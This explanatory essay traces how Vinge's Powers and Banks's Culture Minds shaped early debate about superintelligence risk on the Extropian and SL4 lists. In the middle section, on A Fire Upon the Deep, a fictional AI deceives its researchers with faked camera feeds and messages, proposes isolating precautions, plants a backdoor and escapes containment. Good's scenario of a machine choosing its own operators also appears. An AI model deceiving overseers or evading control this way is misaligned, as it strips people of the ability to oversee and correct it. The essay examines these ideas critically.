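# Banks's Culture Minds and Vinge's Powers in Early Thinking about AI Risk

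## The two writers and the debate they entered

Vernor Vinge and Iain M. Banks wrote science fiction novels about artificial intelligences far beyond human ability, which Vinge called Powers and Banks called Minds. From the 1990s, a small circle of people, many of them outside universities, argued on mailing lists and later on blogs about what would happen if someone built such a machine, and they used the two writers' inventions as shared examples. The general term for what both men imagined is superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence.

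### Vinge and Banks

Vinge (1944–2024) was an American who wrote most of his fiction while holding a university post. San Diego State University lists him in its computer science department from 1972 to 2000. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* adds that he also taught mathematics and retired to write. His first published story appeared in 1965, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. He won several Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prize, including one for *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the novel that introduced the Powers.

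Banks (1954–2013) came to the subject from literature and politics. The *Biography* on his official website records that he studied English with philosophy and psychology at Stirling University, then worked as a hospital porter, an oil platform technician and a law firm clerk, choosing jobs that left him time to write. He made his name in 1984 with *The Wasp Factory*, a horror-tinged literary novel. He then alternated between literary fiction as Iain Banks and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. Most of the science fiction concerns the Culture, an interstellar society without money or shortage, whose ships and artificial worlds are run by what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M* calls "vast, wry AIs". Banks conceived it partly as a left-wing answer to the American space adventures he grew up reading. Locus' *Iain Banks (1954-2013)* (2013) lists ten Culture books, the last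 published the year before he died of cancer.

These are the works that matter most for the debate about AI:

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Vinge, *True Names*, a novella about hackers in an early version of cyberspace |
| January 1983 | Vinge, "First Word", an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* |
| 1986 | Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime*, a murder mystery on an abandoned Earth |
| 1987 | Banks, *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel |
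| 1992 | Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* |
| 1993 | Vinge, "Technological Singularity", an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored |
| 1994 | Banks, "A Few Notes on the Culture", an essay |
| 1996 | Banks, *Excession*, the Culture novel that puts the Minds in the foreground |
| 2000 | Banks, *Look to Windward* |
| 2012 | Banks, *The Hydrogen Sonata*, the last Culture novel |

Both men also held views about real machines. Vinge argued in essays that superhuman intelligence was coming soon. Banks opened *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), which his friend and fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted to the Usenet discussion network, with the reminder that the Culture "doesn't really exist". But while he treated faster-than-light travel as a convenience of the plot, he thought AI was "probably inevitable" for our own species, provided that we did not destroy ourselves first.

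### The intelligence explosion

The idea of a machine that outthinks its makers predates both writers' work. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) traces it at least to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think better than we do. Turing added that even if people kept the upper hand by switching off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

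Later writers built on an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. An early version appears in Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

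Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) put the argument in the form that people still quote. He began by asserting that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, and those could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

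The first steps are hard to fault, since they follow almost directly from the definition. The claim of an "explosion" needs more support. A machine that designs better than people do will produce an improved machine, but later improvements may be smaller. If each generation gained half as much over its parent as the parent had gained over its own, the total gain could never exceed twice the first. Good had seen a difficulty of this kind. In his 1962 chapter he allowed for a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none, and in a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become too hard to organise, as a business can. An editor of the volume also inserted a paragraph suggesting that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect machines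 to pass us once they match us at design, but it doesn't establish how far or how quickly.

Good expected the gap between matching human intelligence and surpassing it to be small. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that nobody needed a machine as clever as a person, because people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

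Good's conclusion about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a strange safeguard, because people would be learning how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would have to be cooperative and truthful before anyone knew how to make it so. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often leave this clause off. He also found that Good changed his mind late in life. In a 1998 biographical note, written in the third person, Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

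Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway and gave it its lasting name, the singularity. He used the term for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which older models of the future fail. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever-faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes the remark and comments that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, and thought that without it progress would only produce a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his 1983 *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

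### The forums

For most of the 1990s hardly anyone studied the dangers of AI as an academic subject. The people who discussed them most persistently were transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome the limits of their biology, and they did it by email. Among them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who became the circle's most prolific writer on AI risk. The main venues were these:

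- The Extropians list, which Max More's Extropy Institute ran, dates from 1991, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Its subscribers talked about life extension, nanotechnology, libertarian politics and AI.
- SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* records. The initials stand for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky, in *Re: META*, explained that the scale was supposed to measure which future technologies a person could "take in stride", and the fourth level is superhuman intelligence.
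- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, started in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.
- Overcoming Bias was a group blog about human rationality. It began in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors.
- LessWrong, a community blog, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there in February 2009. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* notes that some of its first users came from SL4. Activity fell away in 2015 and 2016, and a new team took the site over in 2017, as Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, recounts.

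The same people and references appear in one venue after another, but the venues had different purposes. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a new list for people who wanted to work on the singularity itself. He praised the Extropians for "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock" but reported a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now. These readers also knew Vinge, who had joined the Extropians list in September 1998 for an open debate of his ideas, which Hanson organised as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

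Subscribers to the Extropians list agreed to keep its early discussions private, and the public copies start in 1996. The open archive therefore does not show how members first discussed Vinge's 1992 novel, or whether they discussed Banks at all before 1996.

### Science fiction as common reading

In October 1997, More asked subscribers to help him update the list of books he recommended to newcomers (*Extropian Principles reading list*, More 1997). Two of his top ten were fiction. His longer list had fifteen entries in its fiction section, but he admitted that he had no good book on AI to offer. The fiction section includes Vinge's *True Names* and "The Ungoverned", but not *A Fire Upon the Deep* or anything by Banks.

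The replies show how seriously the subscribers took novels. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Extropian Principles reading list*, wanted to make *Permutation City*, by the Australian novelist Greg Egan, required reading, a rating he did not give even to *True Names* or *Marooned in Realtime*. He also recommended Egan's *Quarantine* as "a technical study of why you can't control humans or Powers" by giving them arbitrary goals. He did not explain "Powers", Vinge's word for superintelligences. Five years after *A Fire Upon the Deep* appeared, the word needed no explanation on this list.

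Banks also had readers there, though they mostly discussed his society. In April 1997 Guru George (1997), in *LIT: Culture*, complained that people would have no *reason* to do anything if machines looked after them so well, and that only capitalism could lead to such a world. That September Grant (1997), in *Re: The Culture-List*, recommended *Excession* for concentrating on the AIs and for touching on the Culture's decision to avoid the singularity. He took this as a sign that Banks "understands the issues". The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg listed both writers in *Transhumanist Reading*, on his Transhuman Page. He called Vinge "a favorite of many transhumanists" and gave a plain description of Banks with a link to Banks's notes on the Culture.

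Politics may partly explain the difference. The Extropians leaned libertarian, and Banks had written in those same notes that a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral than a market. Or More, who had promised to list only what he had read, may simply not have read Banks.

Novels belong in this history partly because there was so little other early writing about AI risk. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk has thirteen dated entries up to 1993, and four of them are based on works of fiction. These works include Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots destroy humanity, and D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which a military computer takes control of the planet. For the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser cites Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* alongside Good's papers, but he cites nothing by Banks.

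Vinge also gave an explanation based on the writer's trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, have to produce specific stories about what technology may do, so they were the first to notice that their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not describe. A novelist has to decide what a machine cleverer than us wants and how it treats the people it meets, which an essayist can leave out. Good had found it curious that hardly anyone made his point outside the genre. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," he wrote, in a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post about the paper, reproduces. None of this makes a story into evidence. The reading lists establish what people had read and which words they shared, but showing that a novel changed anyone's conclusions takes more proof.

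The arguments among these readers kept returning to three questions, all open before Vinge or Banks had published any of the works in the table: how far above us such a mind could be, whether anyone could predict what it would do, and whether people could contain it. On the first, Good had offered only his odds against a ceiling. On the second, Julius Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1974 that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to foresee the effects of an ultraintelligent device, though the temptation to speculate "seems irresistible". On the third, Good no longer trusted the power switch as a safeguard by 1970. He pointed out that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots.

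## Vinge's fiction, 1966 to 1992: from a story that could not be written to the Powers

Vinge met superintelligence as a practical problem in writing stories, years before he had a theory about it. He wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, and it was published four years later, according to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, the hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee who has gained human-level intelligence through surgery and a wireless link between his brain and a computer through an experiment. The obvious next step is to do the same to a person. A writer can model a chimpanzee of human intelligence on their own mind, but has no model for a human whose intelligence has been raised by the same amount.

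Vinge never wrote that sequel, though he called it the "important" story. He explains why in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory. Vinge once tried "something similar" and sent it to John Campbell, who edited *Analog*, the magazine that ran "Bookworm, Run!". Campbell rejected it, writing at the top of his letter, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

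Authors can write characters cleverer than themselves, up to a point. An author can spend a month on a reply that the character makes at once, look up whatever the character is supposed to know, and arrange events so that the character's guesses are right. A novelist who plays chess badly can print a brilliant game by copying one from a champion. None of these methods gives the author an idea that no human has had, and a superhuman mind is supposed to have such ideas all the time. To set out that mind's reasoning, the author would have to do the reasoning too.

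Campbell's objection rules out only telling the story from inside the amplified mind, with its reasons laid out for the reader. An author can still describe such a mind from outside, through its effects and people's reactions to it. Vinge drew a wider conclusion. He wrote that he had found himself "precipitated over an abyss", and that history itself would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". That doesn't follow from the writer's problem alone, since someone who could never find a chess champion's moves can still guess that the champion will win.

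It is also unclear how much of this Vinge saw at the time. According to a review on The Alexandrian, the singularity is already present in "Bookworm, Run!", where Vinge treats a superhuman intellect as incomprehensible. But the collection with his remarks about an abyss came out in 1987, four years after he argued for the singularity in *Omni*, so the lesson may have become clearer to him in hindsight.

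### Stopping short

Vinge first got round the problem by bringing characters up to the threshold and ending the story there. In *True Names* (1981), as Salon (1999) describes it, hackers in online disguises fight a malign artificial intelligence for control of a worldwide network. To beat it, the two leading hackers seize so much of the network's computing power that they briefly perceive and think on a scale no person ever has. They then give up that power and return to their normal human abilities. In the last pages one of them, an old woman, is copying herself piece by piece into the machine so that something of her will outlive her body. Vinge ends the novella before the copying is complete, so he doesn't have to tell the story that Campbell said nobody could write.

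In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge skipped the singularity altogether. Its characters spend the crucial years in stasis, with time stopped for them, and come out to find an Earth without people. They have theories about what happened but no way to confirm them. Hal Finney, a subscriber to the Extropians list, first learned of Vinge's singularity from this novel. He pointed out in 1998 that the character who had lived closest to the disappearance remembers technology for something like telepathy, which seemed to be binding everyone into a single group mind.

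Keeping the superhumans offstage spares the author from inventing their thoughts, but it also leaves out most of what a reader worried about them would want to know. The vanished humans of *Marooned in Realtime* may have gone somewhere wonderful or may be dead. Other writers have also kept their superhumans out of view. In a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) said that many hard science fiction writers felt they had to address the singularity, if only to explain why they could keep it "at least partially offstage". He thought it nearly impossible to write a fun story about characters who are "slipping beyond human ken".

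In a reply to Finney, Yudkowsky observed that the early stories are about enhanced humans, and that "Powers of pure AI" first appear in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. This is roughly right, though *True Names* has an artificial villain that hackers can beat. He suggested that improving human brains suits a plot because it takes a long time, while a machine that rewrites itself could outgrow every other character almost at once. To write about such a machine, he said, an author needs "a great big Zone".

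### The Zones of Thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge (1992) finally portrayed superintelligences directly, by confining them to one region of the galaxy. In the novel, how intelligent anything can be depends on where it is. The critic John Clute's *Introduction* (2020) to a later edition describes four regions, and the essay *A Finite Future* (2011) lists the technology that works in each.

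| Zone | Location | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Almost no thought of any kind |
| Slow Zone | Farther out; Earth is here | Human minds, but no faster-than-light travel and no true AI |
| Beyond | The outer galaxy | Faster-than-light travel and machines of about human intelligence |
| Transcend | The outermost reaches and the dark past them | Superhuman minds |

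The limits apply to brains as well as machines. Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone and one of the main characters, once joined a fleet of twenty ships that set off towards the core, where his captain expected to find the oldest civilisations because the stars are closest together there. After a thousand years and 250 light-years, the ships began to fail one after another, sometimes through gross incompetence. The crew were losing the intelligence they needed to connect the failures with the region they were entering, and nobody did. Pham remembers the survivors "staggering around at about IQ 60".

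Another main character, Ravna Bergsndot, is a human librarian who works in the Beyond. She compares the lower Zones to a deep ocean. The beings at the surface are superior to the creatures of the abyss but cannot effectively reach them, though they sometimes fish and sometimes poison the upper levels. She thinks human-level minds would probably not exist without this natural protection. The real galaxy gives us no such protection, and Vinge never proposed that it does.

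Vinge invented the Zones to try out several futures side by side. In his replies to the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, he said that they gave him "a playing field where I can actually play with the different possibilities". The Slow Zone, by his account, is the future in which nobody ever builds a superhuman intelligence. Technical progress runs out after a few hundred years, and people look back on the twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams". He set *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) there, and in his 2005 talk he classed the novel under a scenario he called "Legacy Software Forever". The Transcend is the future after the singularity. The Beyond, which lies between the two, resembles a world where machines reach our level and go no further. Hardly anyone in the AI debate thought such a world would last.

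Vinge defended writing about superhuman intelligence, telling his critics that if it arrived gradually, having speculated about it beforehand would be "a matter of life and death." He also offered the Zones as an example of a superintelligence that people might take for a force of nature. The characters have many guesses about who divided the galaxy and why, but they never find out.

The scheme has a small inconsistency. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, a 1993 essay for an annotated electronic edition, Vinge explains that about a quarter of his manuscript file consisted of comments to himself. In one from June 1991, he concedes that a machine of human intelligence ought to be able to run in the Slow Zone, even if no civilisation there would last long enough to build one from scratch. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

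### Powers and applied theology

Civilisations at the top of the Beyond are always migrating into the Transcend, hoping to build utopias. Some turn into Powers and others become their prey. A Power rarely stays in touch with lesser beings for more than five or ten years, after which it loses interest, changes into something else or dies. Nobody knows which, although the Powers have reportedly given thousands of explanations. Ravna guesses that intelligence goes with flexibility and change, so the fastest minds also pass away fastest. She adds that superhumanity can arise so quickly in the Transcend that it destroys the people who created it.

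The people of the Beyond study the Powers in an academic subject called applied theology. Scholars sort Powers into numbered types, record how each type has behaved, and collect cases of civilisations that met with disaster. Ravna estimates that about a third of the subject concerns how to "dance near the flame" without burning. Traders have nicknamed one Power Old One because they have known it for eleven years, which is unheard of. When it starts buying services from Ravna's employer, her manager can tell her that it is a variant of Type 73, a type that is seldom malicious.

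Ravna herself compares the scholars to fish that study human motives, and her employer, the Vrinimi Organization, soon discovers the limits of their method. Vrinimi runs a communications hub called Relay. For about three weeks, Old One's heavy traffic strains the hub but never pushes the overload above five per cent of capacity. Then, within hours, it takes more than sixty per cent, and Relay has to cut off other customers across tens of thousands of planets. The classification of Old One as not malicious was correct, but it didn't predict what Old One would do on a particular afternoon or explain why it had taken an interest in Pham Nuwen.

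### How the High Lab wakes the Blight

The plot centers on the Blight, a Power of the kind the characters call a perversion, meaning one that preys on lesser minds. Vinge describes its birth in a short prologue, and Ravna, Pham and an alien trader called Blueshell fill in the reasoning in a later conversation.

1. Humans from Straumli Realm, a young civilisation high in the Beyond, find an archive that has been off the networks for perhaps five billion years. It lies just inside the Transcend, and its contents are inert data.
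2. A small company of "archaeologist programmers" settles there with their families and calls the place the High Lab. They have chosen a site more than a hundred light-years from Straum. They use their own automation, hold back from building a network link and expect to spend years skimming the top of the archive.
3. The archive contains recipes, and the recipes work. By following them the team builds a local network faster than anything at home, and extends it with further recipes. Eventually their own computers are only front ends to devices they did not design.
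4. Early on, the archive suggests a safety precaution that keeps supply ships away. The team accepts, and for six months nobody visits. The precaution is part of the trap.
5. The local network becomes superhuman "almost without the humans realizing". It feeds them false pictures on every camera and false messages from home. Two stray programs, copies of the researchers Sjana and Arne, understand what is happening and hide from it.
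6. Some of the researchers grow suspicious. They load their children in coldsleep onto a freighter, refit an armed frigate and disguise it all as routine. The new Power sees through the disguise and tolerates it, because it has not finished growing and still has some use for the people.
7. Both ships have already taken off when a routine check of the lab's oldest database turns up a data container that somebody loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours before. The Power rushes through the rest of its growth in seconds and disposes of everyone still on the ground.
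8. The frigate's crew have switched off most of its sensors so that nothing can reach them. The Power gets in anyway, by flickering a laser at a fault sensor that the ship cannot ignore and using a backdoor it had planted earlier. It is milliseconds too late to stop the jump, and the frigate explodes. The freighter escapes, and the Power hardly notices.

The Power concludes that whatever it feared has burned with the frigate. In fact the freighter is carrying it.

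Pham later asks why the team, working in such a remote lab and following instructions that others had tried before, didn't stop the moment anything departed from the record. Blueshell replies that nobody can examine such recipes properly outside the Transcend, and that the recipes become sentient when they run on the machines they describe. Ravna adds that the early stages would have seemed well behaved. Once the devices had leaked into the lab's network, they would have controlled the information that people needed to judge them. They could have framed the most cautious staff as incompetent and invented emergencies that called for more machines with fewer safeguards. Ravna is inferring this from similar cases. The prologue confirms that information was faked but doesn't mention any framing of staff. Vinge argued against confinement in his own voice a year later, in the 1993 essay.

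The team at the High Lab are curious people who hope to get rich, and they take sensible precautions of the wrong kind. Vinge arrived at them by revision. In his first draft, Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. He dropped that version because the storyline around Ravna was weak, not to make a point about AI. The change still matters to anyone who reads the book as a warning, because the disaster in the final version requires neither fools nor villains.

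Vinge was also uneasy about the prologue because part of it follows the newborn Power's thoughts, which Campbell had said nobody could write. "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails," the narrator admits at the start, and in the manuscript Vinge told himself, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" His solution was to translate the Power's thoughts into a series of emotions, among them elation, horror and frustration, with the warning that these are both more and less than a human would feel. The reader learns what the Power wants and fears, but its plans stay vague. It also makes a blunder that a human can follow, which Vinge has to excuse by revealing that something had built blind spots into it from the beginning.

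### Old One, Pham Nuwen and the Countermeasure

Old One is the closest thing in the novel to a friendly superintelligence, but it still treats people as instruments. It assembled Pham from several bodies in a junkyard near Relay, around the one mind it could recover, though he at first appears to be a frozen spacer whom Vrinimi revived from a wreck. When the Blight attacks Relay and kills Old One, the dying Power crams what it can of itself into Pham's head, according to EBSCO's summary. The characters call this residue godshatter.

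Vinge solves Campbell's problem with godshatter. Pham describes it as a narrow thing, not alive and in some ways perhaps not even very smart. It takes over his mind for hours at a time, and afterward he doesn't remember what it worked out. The reader can follow a man carrying out a superhuman plan without being told the plan. Vinge wrote in 1993 that making Pham "what he is" had given him a direct witness to the nature of the Powers.

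Pham spends much of the book afraid that his memories are fake. The remnant of Old One lets him see that they are real only in his last seconds, and explains that he was too strong to control without first casting him "into doubt".

The Countermeasure on the freighter comes from the same archive as the Blight. An intelligence service guesses that some ancient enemy of the Blight scattered copies of a defence wherever the Blight's recipe might survive. The freighter has come down on a medieval planet at the bottom of the Beyond, where no Power would think of going. Pham, Ravna and two alien traders race there, chased by the Blight's fleet. The Countermeasure is a non-conscious machine that looks like mould, and it needs the godshatter in Pham to aim it.

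The Countermeasure uses the Zones as its weapon. It draws energy from the local sun until the sky goes dark, and it pulls back the boundary of the Slow Zone. For a few minutes this helps the enemy fleet, which can fly much faster. Then the boundary surges outward and strands the fleet in the Slow Zone thirty light-years away, about a thousand years' journey at its new speed. Pham expects the surge to reach the Blight itself. On the way it will cross a thousand light-years of inhabited space, or perhaps ten thousand, and everyone there will lose the technology they depend on. Ravna realises that her rescuer "was going to kill a million civilizations". Pham dies as the machine shuts down.

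### What the plot takes for granted

The archive has no weapons and no power of its own, so the whole danger begins as information. Vinge returns to this idea throughout the rest of the book. Blueshell's species depends on mechanical carts of ancient design, which the Blight can use to turn their riders into its servants. During the chase, the Blight's fleet sends the heroes' ship about thirty messages in the format used for maintaining those carts, and Pham has the ship reject them unread. But information does no harm until somebody supplies a machine and runs it, and at the High Lab the victims did this willingly for about a year. Vinge also noticed that he had been inconsistent. In a note beside the laser scene, he worries that readers will wonder why the Blight can seize a frigate in an instant but cannot later subvert the heroes' ship.

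Vinge also assumes that the machine grows faster than its overseers can follow. In the last ten seconds at the High Lab, it goes through "more change than ten thousand years of a human civilization". This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but Good's machine has to invent each improvement and may find the next one harder. The Blight had been a finished Power five billion years earlier, and the High Lab is restoring it from a stored copy, in a region whose physics favours it. The speed of that restoration therefore doesn't show how fast a new design would improve.

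Rescue comes only from other Powers, or from something greater still. The humans and their alien allies are brave, and the copies of Sjana and Arne help the Countermeasure to escape, but nothing that ordinary people build or decide could defeat the Blight. They are lucky that it had an enemy. They cannot check what the Countermeasure will do before Pham sets it off, and nobody consults the civilisations in its path. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the danger persists in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011). People have also disputed whether a story like this can count as evidence about real machines.

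Vinge is less gloomy about Powers than this plot suggests. Perversions are rare in his galaxy, and the Blight is unusual even among them. The intelligence service that studies it finds no sign that it is still developing, and considers it "in some ways" less than a Power, since it may never lose interest in ruling lesser beings. Most Powers leave people alone because they have little interest in them and because the Zones make the rest of the galaxy hard to reach. The second reason would not apply on an Earth without Zones.

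## Banks's Minds, 1987 to 2012: superintelligences that choose to look after people

Banks's Minds live among people and look after them, whereas Vinge's Powers mostly ignore people. By the time of the novels, the Minds have been doing this for thousands of years. A Mind is a self-aware AI that runs a starship or an artificial world and is far more intelligent than any human. The Culture also has drones, which are free-floating robots of roughly human intelligence, and many machines that aren't conscious.

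### What a Mind runs

In "A Few Notes on the Culture", Banks compares a Mind to a brain and its ship to a body. The Mind is "the important bit", and the rest of the ship keeps it alive and moves it about. Minds think largely in hyperspace, where light travels faster, so they can compute faster than normal space allows. The Mind at the centre of *Consider Phlebas* (1987) is a mirrored ellipsoid about the size of a bus and weighs some 15,000 tons. In the novel, a large ship's Mind can store 10^30 bytes, or a million million million terabytes.

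The largest ships, General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and carry millions of people. Each one holds all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the Culture can do, so Banks rates it as the equal of at least a large state and arguably of a whole planet. But most citizens live on Orbitals. An Orbital is a ring about three million kilometres across that orbits a star and spins roughly once a day, which gives its inner surface gravity and a cycle of day and night. It has twenty times the surface area of the Earth and room for perhaps 50 billion people. An AI at the centre, often a Mind, runs or helps to run the transport, factories, repairs, communications, library and shipping traffic.

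Banks conveys the speed of machine thought by slowing the story down. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, collects examples from *Excession* (1996). In under two seconds, one drone checks all its systems, scans its surroundings, reviews its situation and gets through an insightful monologue. For a drone, a month is "like a sequence of life sentences". But a drone is not a Mind, and the very fast thinking in these passages doesn't necessarily include thoughts no human could have.

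In their spare time, Banks's Minds imagine whole universes with different physical laws and live in them. They call the place Infinite Fun. Banks says that these games are beyond human understanding, but not what the Minds discover in them. He therefore gets round Campbell's objection partly as Vinge did, by not describing the superhuman thinking. He does show the Minds' conversation, which is witty, vain, worried and easy to follow. Infinite Fun is also risky, because a Mind that forgets the physical world is easy to destroy. If somebody cuts off its power, it becomes "a lump of matter", like any other computer.

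### Citizens, guests and pets

The Culture has no money and no laws. People live for about 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and work only if they enjoy it. People with bad manners get fewer party invitations. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they don't kill again.

In principle, the Culture is also very democratic. Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected, human or machine, has one vote. But a Hub or another supervising machine usually carries out the result, while humans serve mostly as liaison officers on a rota. Humans have even less say on ships. A ship does not need the humans on board, and Banks describes their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He writes that even the most arrogant ships usually "at least pretend to listen"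 when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

Humans do sometimes influence the Culture's decisions. Before the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight. The losing side, the Peace faction, declared itself neutral and left, and long afterwards it still had millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. *Consider Phlebas* also has Referrers, rare humans whose judgement the Minds consult on very hard problems. Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, notes that even Fal 'Ngeestra, one of the Referrers, can't say exactly what the Culture is. Banks did not show Referrers in the later novels, and by *Excession* the humans are mostly busy with their love lives while the ships deal with the crisis.

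The votes are also weaker evidence of self-government than they seem. Jacobs (2009) points out in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that Minds invented Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone notices that the hero's personality changes when he spends nearly all his time speaking a foreign language. If the Minds designed the language in which voters form their opinions, a free vote may still give the Minds much of what they want.

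Banks was firm that the machines are citizens, not tools. He says in his essay that nobody exploits a machine, because the Culture can automate any job with equipment well below the level at which consciousness might appear. The Culture's AIs would regard a computer that runs a factory as a "glorified calculator", no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Conscious machines have a vote, and destroying an AI's personality counts as murder. A few AIs turn out antisocial, as some humans do. They cannot carry on as they were, but the Culture lets them choose between a redesign in which they cooperate, a more limited role, and a restricted exile.

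In a 2010 email interview published in Roberts (2014), Banks said his humanism included the rights of AIs and aliens, if either turned up. He also said that to become anything like the Culture, we would have to develop AIs "and let them be themselves", which he called a big ask.

### Why the Minds are kind

In the essay, Banks grants that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us. If they were willing to deal with us, he thinks it "quite possible" that they would agree to help with the aims of the civilisation they came from. He also suggests that programmers might be able to tune their software in that direction.

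For almost all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed its new AIs "within very broad parameters", which Banks lists in his essay. A Culture AI wants to live, to experience things and to understand, and it finds its existence and its own thinking rewarding or even enjoyable. The list includes nothing about people, obedience or kindness. The idea that the Minds are good because somebody programmed them to be good isn't in the essay, so a reader who holds it has either added it or taken it from a later novel.

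The later novel, *Look to Windward* (2000), contains a short history of AI. According to a passage that Fetlińska quotes, anyone building a mind that could easily outgrow their own would be foolish to create "a being which loathed you" and might plan to exterminate them. The passage gives the builders a good reason to want a friendly machine but no method for making one. By the time of the novels, the Culture hardly needs a method because friendly Minds design the next generation. The first such machine is the hard case because biological people had to build it without that help. Banks left the story of the Culture's formation untold. He describes the formation as "a lot less easy and more troubled" than one might expect, and he told Roberts that he had never worked out the history.

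The novels give at least as much support to a different explanation, upbringing. *Look to Windward* says that AIs reflect the "civilisational demeanour" of the species that made them, so part of the makers' character always survives in the machine. Experience then adds to that character. One ship in *Excession* recalls that it had a duty to get to know its passengers, and says that in this position "you rapidly develop, if you don't possess it originally, an interest" in people. It has favourites, keeps up with them after they leave, and trades stories with other ships about whose career flourished and whose romance failed.

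A Mind could, however, be interested in people without respecting them. The ship *Sleeper Service* carries people in suspended animation and arranges their bodies in scenes copied from famous paintings and battles. A collector might do the same with butterflies, but the ship always asks the sleepers for permission first, which it learned to do from the Culture. If upbringing explains the Minds, then a cruel civilisation should expect cruel machines. Banks worried that our own species might be too "determinedly stupid and aggressive" to become like the Culture, but he did not ask what sort of AI such a species would raise.

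Other passages suggest that intelligence brings goodness by itself. Banks considers a Von Neumann machine, a device that, unless stopped, would copy itself until the universe contained nothing else. He asks what the point would be and "where is the fun in that?" He argues that an AI would find the plan mad, ludicrous and boring, because a uniform world that it already understood would be "anathema to any self-respecting AI". In 2010 he still hoped that we might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are".

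This argument is weak because boredom does not come from intelligence alone. Culture AIs would find endless copying dull because their designers made them want new experiences. A machine that wanted only to make copies would have no reason to stop, however clever it became. Banks admits that such machines appear now and then, probably by accident. He expects cleverer and more rounded beings to defeat them soon, and to want only to adjust the machines' software "and make friends". His claim about who would win depends on the rounded beings being there first.

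Banks's own fiction also counts against the idea that intelligence alone leads to kindness. In *Look to Windward*, various civilisations have tried to build AIs with none of their makers' character, morality or values, which the characters call "perfect AIs". Almost as soon as such an AI is switched on, it leaves the material universe for good, without harming or helping its makers. Within the novels, then, the Minds' goodness has to come from how they are made and who brings them up.

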